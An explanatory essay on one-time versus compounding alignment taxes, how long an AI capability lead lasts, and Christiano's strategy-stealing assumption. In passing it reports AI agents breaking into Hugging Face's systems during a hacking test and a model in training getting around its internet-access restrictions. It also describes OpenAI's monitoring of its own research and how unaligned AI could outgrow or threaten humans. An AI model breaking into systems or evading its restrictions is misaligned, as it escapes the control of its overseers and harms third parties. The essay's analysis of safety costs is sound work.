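# One-time and compounding alignment taxes, and how long an AI capability lead lasts

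## What are an alignment tax and a capability lead?

An alignment tax, also called a safety tax, is what a developer gives up by making an AI system safe, compared with building the same system without the safety work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The developer may spend more money, researchers' time or computing power, or end up with a system that does some tasks worse.

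A capability lead is how far one developer is ahead of a rival, conveniently measured in time. A company has a six-month lead if its rival, working at its own pace, needs six months to reach what the company can do today. When the leading developer bears an alignment tax, the tax uses up part of its lead. How much of the lead remains after a year or three depends on whether the tax is one-time or compounding.

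### Where the term comes from

According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of *alignment tax* was in a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who had argued two years earlier that aligning a very capable AI would add significant development time.

With an alignment tax of zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version of a system, because the aligned one would be just as good and cost no more. If alignment removed all of a system's performance, developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and no useful system. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, and Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate so that they all accept it. The other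 is to reduce the tax, by advancing kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds already in use.

Paying the alignment tax depends on the developer's willingness, which weakens when a competitor refuses to pay. Reducing the tax lowers the willingness required of every developer, including the competitor. A capability lead matters mostly for paying the tax, because a developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety and still be ahead afterwards.

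### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples date from the GPT-3 era, so the numbers are old, but the definitions still apply.

There is a performance tax on a capability when the more aligned version of a model scores lower on it than the unaligned version. The same safety work can lower scores on one capability but not on another. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into the tuning process recovered most of the loss. The tax on usability was negative, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar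 size. An untuned model isn't trained to be helpful, so getting useful answers from it takes some work.

Development taxes are what the developer spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that expense depended little on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort.

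The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model (one trained on a large body of text but not yet aligned) and having a version aligned well enough to release. In Leike's account, the team first collected prompts and example answers and tuned the model on them. It then gathered human comparisons between answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, used that model to train the main one, and had people evaluate the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. Once the team had code and data to reuse, it took about three. Leike warned against assuming that this improvement will continue, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, and the time saved on the old ones will not transfer.

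All three discourage developers from doing alignment work, and competition makes this worse. Customers who want a particular capability can switch to a similar model that is better at it because its maker skipped the safety step. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too high where customers can switch suppliers easily. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. He noted that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

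### Converting lost performance into compute

A drop of three points on a test is hard to compare with a million dollars or a month's delay. Leike therefore measured lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to recover it. If the model needs T% more compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the alignment tax is T%.

The usual way to improve a model's performance at the time of use is "best-of-n", in which the model produces n answers to the same question and a selection step keeps the best one. Suppose the aligned model must always produce two answers to match the unaligned model's single answer. It then uses 100% more compute, so the tax is 100%.

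Leike's second example contains a slip. He supposed that the aligned model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks, and multiplied 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. A reader pointed out in a comment that this counts all the compute for the hard tasks as extra, although the unaligned model would also have had to answer them once. For 100 tasks at one unit of compute per answer, the unaligned model uses 100 units. The aligned model uses 90 units on the easy tasks and 4 × 10 = 40 on the hard ones, or 130 in all, so the tax is 30%. In general, if a fraction f of tasks needs n answers instead of one, the tax is f × (n − 1), which gives 100% for the first example and 30% for the second.

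The conversion works only if more attempts can recover what the model lost and there is a way to identify the best one. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, sampling it more will not produce an answer.

An alignment tax that is large as a percentage can still be a small expense. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before any tax, a 1,000% tax would multiply the cost by eleven, to 11% of the budget. That might be quite affordable, whereas even a 1% tax on every query from paying customers would affect the price.

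### How to measure a lead

Measuring a lead requires a general measure of capability. A single benchmark (a standard test with a score) works badly because models soon reach the top of it, and after that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, explains that Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models tested on several of them, then fits one capability score per model.

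The scale of Epoch's index is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. On the original scale, Epoch estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is about 12 points on the present scale. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index with new data. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind a May 2026 analysis and 161.7 in the 1 September data.

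The index is useful for measuring leads because progress on it has been close to a straight line. By contrast, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an evaluation organisation, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. If one developer is exactly 129 days behind another, the follower is at one hour when the leader reaches two, and at eight hours when the leader reaches sixteen. The gap has grown from one hour to eight, but the follower is still 129 days behind. Epoch therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns each doubling into a step of equal size and puts progress on a roughly straight line.

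If scores rise in a straight line, a developer that gains v points a year needs G/v years to cover a gap of G points. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer), the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026. With the earlier, non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore takes six months to cover at the current pace and would have taken fourteen months at the earlier one.

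The lead as defined above is the gap divided by the rival's pace. Researchers mostly publish lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and so depend on the leader's pace. The two figures agree only while both developers progress equally fast. With a gap of 7 points and a leader moving at 14 points a year, the lag is six months. A rival that also moves at 14 points a year needs six months to reach the leader's present level, but one that moves at 10 needs more than eight.

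### How large leads are at present

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

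These two results do not quite agree. At 14 points a year, eight points takes nearly seven months, not four. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's test for catching up, which an open model passes if it beats the closed one in 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. This stricter figure is probably better for judging when a rival has drawn level.

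The lag also depends on the skill under test, as the findings that Epoch has published since late 2025 show, most of them listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

| Published | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Capabilities index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
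| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2025 lag corresponded to about 7 points. The last two rows of the table measure different things from the first two, so the table doesn't show that the gap doubled in a year.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured it only on the day an open model came out, using a different index, made by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, scored 51 on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Measuring only on release days also favors the follower, because it leaves out the weeks between releases, which Epoch's daily average includes.

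Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their strongest systems. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version of a new Anthropic model that METR examined in autumn 2026 was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

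The margins between the top companies are far thinner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the record on the index from April 2026 until June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat it by 0.8 points. At 14 points a year, that lead is worth about three weeks, and it is well within the uncertainty of either score. Globaia counts twelve times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another. A developer with a three-week lead, unlike one with a six-month lead, can put very little time into safety work before it falls behind.

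The trend may not stay linear. According to Globaia, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. Adding other companies' models reduces the speedup from 1.9 times to 1.4. An 8-point gap takes a bit over six months to close at 15 points a year and a little over three months at 29, so the same lead in points can last about half as long.

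### One loss, or a loss every year

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that does no safety work, and the two otherwise progress at the same speed. If safety work delays the leader by two months but doesn't slow it afterwards, its lead shrinks to four months and stays there. This kind of cost is a level penalty. If the work instead makes the leader 10% slower for as long as it continues, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress in the first year and another 1.2 in the second. This kind of accumulating cost is a growth penalty.

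Leike wrote in his essay that an alignment solution that kept working however capable models became would be a one-time development cost. He also wrote that performance taxes could compound from one generation of models to the next if each generation had a higher tax than the one before. So to estimate how long a careful developer stays ahead, we need to know whether the tax shortens the lead once or repeatedly, as well as its size as a percentage.

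## When is a safety cost paid once, and when does it compound?

We can measure both kinds of cost by how many months safety work puts a developer behind where it would otherwise have been. Under a level penalty, the developer is always d months behind. Under a growth penalty, it makes only 1 − τ months of progress in each calendar month, where τ is the growth tax rate, so after t months it is τ × t months behind.

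A level penalty can set a company back more than a growth penalty at first. For the first 20 months, a single two-month delay is worse than an ongoing 10% slowdown, and after that the slowdown is worse. A repeated delay doesn't necessarily compound. A company could spend a month checking every model it builds and lose only one month in total, provided the checking never slows down work on the next model.

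### Whether the next model has to wait

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a rival that does no safety work. Both need six months to build each generation of model, and the leader also does one month of safety work on each. Once a model finishes training, the leader can either do the safety work while building the next model or finish it before starting the next one. In the table, the leader starts its first model at month 0 and the rival starts at month 4.

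| Generation | Rival releases | Leader releases, safety work alongside | Lead | Leader releases, next model waits | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 10 | month 7 | 3 months | month 7 | 3 months |
| 2 | month 16 | month 13 | 3 months | month 14 | 2 months |
| 3 | month 22 | month 19 | 3 months | month 21 | 1 month |
| 4 | month 28 | month 25 | 3 months | month 28 | none |

In this example, the leader is four months ahead of its rival, each generation takes six months to develop, and each model needs one month of safety work. If the leader does that work while developing the next model, every release is one month late and the lead stays at three months. If the next model has to wait for the work to finish, each generation takes seven months, and the lead is gone after four generations, or 28 months. The rival then releases the fifth generation a month before the leader does. The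 growth tax rate is 1/7, about 14%, because the leader takes seven months to make six months' worth of progress. Dividing the four-month lead by that rate also gives 28 months.

The two schedules are identical for the first generation, so an outsider who sees one model come out a month late can't tell whether the delay will compound. To tell, they would need to know whether the safety work also holds up the start of the next model. Safety work that delays only the release is a level penalty, while safety work that delays the start of the next model every time is a growth penalty.

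Safety work done alongside research can still cause growing delays, though, if the safety team can't keep up. Suppose the leader finishes training a model every six months, and its one safety team handles one model at a time and needs eight months for each. The first model is ready for release eight months after its training ends. The second has to wait two months for the team, so it comes out ten months after its training ends, and the third comes out after twelve. Research continues at full speed, but the release delay grows by two months per generation until the leader hires a second team. The case is plausible, since OpenAI at first needed about nine months for GPT-3.

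In that situation the leader's unreleased models are still four months ahead of the rival's, while its released models fall steadily behind. A company that needs customers loses ground, but one that mainly wants to use its best models for its own research may not.

### The same filter on a product and on research

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model it considered capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards on the public version would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities at first. These restrictions make the product less useful, but interrupting a customer's task doesn't stop OpenAI from training its next model. If the safeguards make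 Astra and each of its successors about as useful as a model two months older, OpenAI's products stay two months behind where they would have been.

OpenAI also runs similar monitoring on its own research. It extended this monitoring after an incident in July in which its AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm here interrupts an experiment that the next model may depend on, instead of a customer of the public product.

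OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. With a fixed supply of computing power, 100 of every 120 units go to the research, so the monitored work shrinks by a sixth. If monitored work makes up half of the company's research computing, the total loss is about 8%. Research probably slows by less than that, because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. OpenAI also says that the overhead varies a lot by type of work, so 20% is a rough average.

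Whether this overhead compounds depends partly on how the developer responds to it. Suppose a training run takes two months of a six-month generation, and monitoring makes it take a fifth longer. If the developer lets the run finish, each generation adds another 12 days of delay. If the developer instead stops the run on schedule, the model is slightly weaker but the next one starts on time. As long as the computing budget grows at a steady rate, training with a sixth less computing power sets every model back by about the same amount, so this is a level penalty. The developer could also buy more computing power, in which case the cost is money.

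The second option is no longer purely a level penalty if researchers use the weaker model to write code and run experiments. They then get a little less done, which delays the next model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves safety costs from products to research as models become more capable. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the lower level, High, it mainly requires safeguards before release. At the upper level, Critical, it requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and development must halt until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. But High capability also requires security controls during development and, in cybersecurity, safeguards before OpenAI uses a model widely internally.

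OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in September 2026, seven months after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Some of the resulting costs are one-time, such as rebuilding its research environments so that a compromised experiment can't reach the internet. Others, like the monitoring, continue for as long as the company trains models of this kind. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its frontier research, but it gave no figure for the delay, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from rebuilding and how much will recur.

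### Pauses

A pause in training delays the next model, but a single pause is still a level penalty. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

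Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, twice the margin by which Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record in June. The same delay matters less against Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up an eighth of a twelve-month lead and more of a shorter one.

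The loss could be smaller than six weeks if Anthropic's researchers use the time to prepare the training run better. It could also be larger, because Anthropic also announced a staff move that might not end in January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. If they were working on capabilities and return to it after the delay, the move is part of the same one-time loss. If they stay in safety work, Anthropic has fewer people building each later model, which is a growth penalty unless it hires replacements.

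Pauses can also recur. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

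The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. A developer that lost 25 days of progress every six months would be about 14% slower, the same as in the example where the next model waits. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress because some smaller-scale work continued during the first pause, and two pauses are too few to establish a rate. But if each increase in capability brings new incidents, and each incident stops training for a week or two, then what look like one-time delays add up to a growth penalty.

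### Reviews before every training run

Safety reviews are repeated by design. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company also required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, and acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases.

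If a generation has four such stages and each review stops all other work for a week, the developer loses four weeks per generation, again about the same as in the worked example. But much of the review work may not need to hold anything up. The developer can write down its security arrangements and monitoring plan while the previous stage is still running. It can't evaluate how a model behaves at the end of a stage until that stage is over, so this part of the review probably has to happen between stages. A developer that wants reviews without a large growth penalty therefore has a reason to prepare whatever it can in advance and make the final evaluation fast. Cutting the evaluation short would also save time, but it would defeat the purpose of the review.

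Whether a review reduces the lead also depends on whether the rival has to pass it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has said that its halt in training hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards. It therefore proposes common standards, so that companies that take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice look large when it asks others to accept the same rules. But if both developers in the example spent seven months on each generation, the leader would stay four months ahead, regardless of OpenAI's motives.

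Amodei's proposals for legislation would impose both one-time and compounding costs. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Blocking deployment alone would delay a product, while blocking training would delay whatever the developer planned to build next. With a threshold at each new level of capability, the training delays would add up.

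### Giving up a training method for good

Some safety measures rule out a way of training models. For example, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, at least for the time being. Later models can still start on time under this restriction, but they can gain less than they would have with the better method. The penalty may therefore not be one-time, even if it looks that way when we check only when the next model starts.

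Suppose a developer improves by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or 7 points in a six-month generation. If training with live internet access would make any model 1 point better, giving it up is a level penalty of a little under a month. But suppose the developer would also have kept finding better ways to use live access, adding 1 more point in every generation. Without it, the developer gains only 6 points per generation instead of 7. A four-month lead equals about 4.7 points, so a rival that gains the full 7 closes it in 28 months. The lead lasts just as long in the example where a month of safety work delays the start of every model, even though no model starts late here.

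A more careful test therefore considers what the next model gains as well as when work on it starts. The gains are harder to observe, because nobody can measure the improvements a developer would have got from a method it isn't using. The developer may also find a substitute, such as training on saved copies of websites. If the substitute works nearly as well, the lasting loss is small and most of the safety cost is the engineering work of setting it up.

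### When lost sales slow down research

Safety costs that fall on a product can also slow research by reducing the developer's revenue. Leike pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that each day of delay costs a developer the revenue it would have earned from the unaligned model, and that a less capable product is worth less to customers. A developer that pays for computing power out of revenue then has less computing power for its next model.

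The effect of a safety filter on research spending depends on whether the filter keeps driving customers away. If it costs the developer 5% of its sales once, and research spending falls in proportion, the research budget is 5% smaller than it would have been. If it instead drives away another 5% of the remaining customers every year, the budget is 14% smaller after three years, and the gap is still widening. Continued losses are more likely where customers can switch easily and the rival's product has no such filter.

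For the largest companies this effect is probably weak over a few months. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, so it could pay for its next model without the revenue from an earlier release. Its shares also rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices can move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Serving customers also takes computing power, so a developer that is short of it might do more research with fewer customers for a while, although the lost income would eventually hurt it. For a smaller company without large reserves, a product filter that drives away a major customer could directly delay the next training run.

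### Fixed work for each generation

In the same essay, Leike considered how large an alignment tax we can accept if AI systems do the alignment research. He described one scenario in which each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and another in which a fixed amount of work produces a single solution that keeps working however capable models become.

In the first scenario, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of the work from 1% of a new model's budget to 11%. The developer pays this for every generation, but whether it compounds depends on where the 11% comes from. If the developer can raise the extra money and do the work alongside the next model, its rate of progress doesn't change. If the money comes out of a fixed budget and each generation takes 11% longer as a result, a six-month generation takes about 6.7 months. A four-month lead then lasts about six generations,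 or 40 months. Leike thought the time-to-deployment tax would matter more than the computing cost in this kind of work, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research couldn't keep up with capabilities.

He added that the 11% figure is reassuring only if performance taxes don't rise and compound from one generation to the next. He probably means that each generation of aligned models does the alignment work for the next. If making a model safe also makes it worse at research, the developer needs more computing power to get the same work out of it, and a tax that rises with every generation keeps increasing the computing power required.

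If the tax starts at 1,000% and doubles with each generation, the alignment work costs 11% of the budget for the first generation, 21% for the second, 41% for the third and 81% for the fourth. If the developer again has to cover these costs by lengthening each generation, it loses about 0.7 months in the first, 1.3 in the second and 2.5 in the third. This uses up a four-month lead during the third generation instead of the sixth.

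This is worse than a growth penalty because the rate of loss increases as well as the total. Leike gave no evidence that taxes rise this way. The alignment process got quicker with GPT-3, but he warned against counting on that to continue.

### One solution that keeps working

In the second scenario, Leike considered only whether the most money humanity could raise before it is too late exceeds the total cost of finding the solution. If humanity could raise $50 billion and the research would cost $1 billion without any tax, even a tax of 4,900% would be affordable. If the research would cost $40 billion before the tax, any tax above 25% would make it unaffordable. Leike concluded that the tax matters little for the outcome unless the untaxed cost is already close to the most humanity could raise.

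Safety work can take a leader's time as well as its money. A solution that takes six months of the leader's whole effort is a level penalty, but a leader who was four months ahead ends up two months behind. If the leader then publishes the solution, as Leike thinks developers should, the rival can use it without repeating the work. The leader still loses the six months only once, and both can now build safe models.

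A safety technique that works for every future model could still require a fifth more computing power whenever a model runs. If the developer also has to use it in its own research, the extra computation could slow down every later generation. *Safety tax functions* contrasts a solution that lets us stop devoting resources to safety with a need to devote a constant share of them forever, and treats both as special cases of a tax that varies with capability. Leike's scalable solution belongs entirely to the first case only if using it takes almost no resources.

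## How long does a lead last under each kind of cost?

A lead survives a level penalty if the penalty is smaller than the lead. Under a growth penalty, the lead runs out after a time that depends on its size and the growth tax rate. Both results are simple arithmetic, not published forecasts. They assume the leader and its rival would progress at the same steady pace if neither did safety work.

### When the rival catches up

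We can measure capability in months of untaxed progress, so that the rival gains one month's worth every calendar month. The rival starts at 0 and reaches t after t months. The leader starts at ℓ, its lead.

Suppose the leader pays a level penalty of d months and otherwise progresses at full speed. After t months it has reached ℓ + t − d, so its lead is

(ℓ + t − d) − t = ℓ − d.

The elapsed time t cancels out, so a developer that has a four-month lead and pauses once for six weeks is still about two and a half months ahead after two years or after twenty. As long as the pause d is shorter than the lead ℓ, the latecomer never catches up.

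Under a growth penalty the leader gains only 1 − τ months of progress per month. After t months it has reached ℓ + (1 − τ) × t, so its lead is

ℓ + (1 − τ) × t − t = ℓ − τ × t.

The lead falls to zero when t = ℓ / τ. After that the rival is ahead, and its advantage grows by τ months every month.

| Growth tax rate | A 3-week lead lasts | A 4-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
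| 5% | 60 weeks | 80 months | 20 years |
| 10% | 30 weeks | 40 months | 10 years |
| 25% | 12 weeks | 16 months | 4 years |
| 50% | 6 weeks | 8 months | 2 years |

Claude Fable 5 took the record on Epoch's index in June by a margin of roughly three weeks. Epoch puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, and Amodei estimates the American lead over Chinese developers at up to twelve months. A 10% tax would use up a twelve-month lead in a decade and a three-week lead in seven months.

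Many developers will have both a one-time delay and an ongoing slowdown, and then the lead lasts (ℓ − d) / τ. If a developer with a four-month lead spends one month rebuilding its research environments and is 10% slower from then on, its lead lasts 30 months, compared with 40 months if it had only the slowdown.

If the rival also does some safety work, the difference between the two tax rates determines how fast the gap closes. If the leader's rate is 10% and the rival's is 5%, a gap of four months' untaxed progress takes 80 months to close. If both rates are 10%, it never closes.

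Published lags need a correction before we can use them as ℓ, because they depend on the leader's pace. If the leader was 25% slower throughout a six-month lag, an untaxed rival needs four and a half months to cover the same distance. Dividing four and a half months by the 25% tax rate gives a lead that lasts 18 months, whereas dividing the uncorrected lag would give 24.

### Whether the leader reaches its target first

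A rival that catches up after 40 months is no threat to a leader that needed to stay ahead for only 30. The leader may want to be first to some target level of capability, such as a system good enough to do most of the research on making later systems safe. Suppose it would take the leader T months to get there without any safety work. With a growth penalty it takes T / (1 − τ) months. The rival needs T + ℓ months, because it first has to make up the lead. The leader arrives first if

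T / (1 − τ) < T + ℓ,

and subtracting T from both sides gives

ℓ > T × τ / (1 − τ).

The right-hand side is the time the tax adds before the leader reaches the target. If the target is 24 months away, a 10% tax adds 2.7 months. A leader with a four-month lead then arrives in month 26.7, ahead of the rival, which arrives in month 28. A 25% tax adds 8 months, so the leader arrives in month 32, four months after the rival. An untaxed rival eventually overtakes the leader in both cases, but with the 10% tax it does so in month 40, more than a year after the leader has reached the target.

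The highest tax a leader can bear is ℓ / (T + ℓ). With a four-month lead, that is 40% if the target is six months away, 14% if it is two years away and 6% if it is five years away. Christiano made a rougher version of this point in a 2019 forum discussion, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*. He wrote that if the leading developers are willing to accept a disadvantage for safety, the disadvantage they can bear is roughly as large as their lead, although the real situation is messier. The formula also includes the time to the target, which matters as much as the lead does, so doubling both leaves the highest bearable tax unchanged.

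Nobody knows T in advance. With a four-month lead and a 10% tax, the leader still wins if the target turns out to be 35 months away instead of 24, but loses if it is 37 months away. A level penalty causes the same delay whatever T is, so a developer that pauses once for six weeks reaches every later target six weeks late. A 10% growth penalty causes less delay than that pause for targets up to about a year away, and more for more distant ones.

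If research doesn't speed up over time, the leader reaches the target at the same time whether it works 10% slower for 26.7 months or works at full speed for 24 months and then stops for 2.7 months of safety work just before the target. Timing matters once AI systems do much of the research, because a delay then also postpones the systems that would have sped up the next stage.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

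Some contests have no target at which the winner can stop competing. Countries, companies and AI systems may compete for money and influence for a very long time, and what matters is the share each ends up with. In 2019 Christiano proposed a way to think about those shares, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence is flexible in that the humans can decide later what to do with it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

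The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the strategy is available to both players, so neither has to watch the other and copy its moves.

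Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, had applied similar reasoning to coalitions. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should expect to keep 99%. Christiano thought a large majority could do better in practice, because it can stop a minority from doing harm.

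The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same profitable business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. The assumption is less plausible for strategies that depend on other people's support. Someone who prefers to work with people who share their values benefits more if those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not vice versa.

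### Why a growth penalty breaks it

Taylor's symmetry argument fails if aligned AI systems are persistently less effective than unaligned ones. A 99-to-1 advantage is about 6.6 doublings, so an unaligned AI whose resources double every year needs 6.6 years to reach what the humans have now. This is the humans' lead, ℓ. If safety makes the humans' resources grow 10% more slowly, then by the same formula as before, the AI catches up after 6.6 / 0.1, or 66 years. If they grow 25% more slowly, it takes a little over 26 years.

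A one-time penalty of ordinary size does far less damage. If safety work costs the humans half of everything they own, but only once, their share falls from 99% to 98% and stays there.

The length of the contest also matters. Suppose both sides stop growing after 30 years, perhaps because no unclaimed resources remain. With the 10% penalty, the AI's resources have doubled 30 times and the humans' only 27 times. The humans' advantage has shrunk from 99:1 to about 12:1, so they still hold more than 92% of the total. Slower growth also gives the humans more time. If the AI's resources double every ten years, it needs more than six centuries to catch up.

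If aligned systems were just as effective, the shares would stay constant without any agreement between the two sides. In an earlier Arbital essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano makes the related point that if we can build AI systems that are both efficient and safe, we have dealt with the most serious risks however badly society coordinates. He doesn't think the technical solution has to be perfect, because strength in either technology or coordination can make up for some weakness in the other.

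Christiano himself didn't think the strategy-stealing assumption was strictly true, but he considered it a good enough approximation to plan around. He listed eleven ways it could fail and thought AI alignment was the most important. In the extreme case, every sufficiently smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, so building one is an excellent strategy for anyone who wants paperclips and useless to everyone else. An alignment tax is a milder case, in which everyone can use smart AI but people who want it to be safe get less out of it.

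Saving is another item on the list. If the AI puts all its resources into influencing the long-run future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with nearly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even recover by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow. If they keep spending part of the returns every year, their savings grow more slowly than the AI's, and the level penalty becomes a growth penalty.

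### Rivals that don't need to outgrow anyone

A minority can also win without growing faster. One reader objected to Christiano that a hidden group with a fraction of a percent of the world's resources might destroy everyone else in a first strike. The majority could in principle use the same strategy, but not if it doesn't know it has an enemy. Another reader answered that Christiano's list already covered this, because it includes the fragility of humans and the advantage of people who don't mind destroying the world. The first reader replied that Christiano should then have stated much earlier that his argument, which starts with a majority holding 99% of the resources, assumes nobody can strike like that.

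Threats have a similar effect. Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority can't copy this because it has too much to lose. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reader's comment on his list, explains that Taylor's proof doesn't cover such cases because it requires one side's gain to always be the other side's loss. Here, both sides lose if the minority carries out its threat. The comment's other group of failures involves goals that make it inherently easier to gather influence, for example because they are easier to check or to coordinate around.

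The formula ℓ / τ is of little use in the cases involving strikes and threats, because a minority can jump from 1% to half or more in a single step. It applies better to the second group, where some goals have a steady advantage in the competition for resources.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued that Christiano had left out a basic conflict between keeping users in control and competing with unaligned AI. Christiano wanted to build corrigible AI systems, which keep their users informed and in control and let them correct mistakes. He described such systems as acting on their users' short-term preferences. Dai argued that an unaligned AI is free to plan decades ahead better than any human can, so an aligned AI that has to respect its user's mistakes and limited foresight will do much worse.

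In Christiano's view, even an AI that understood nothing about its user could pursue whatever helps with many different long-term goals. And if the user expected a rival to be gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by doing the same.

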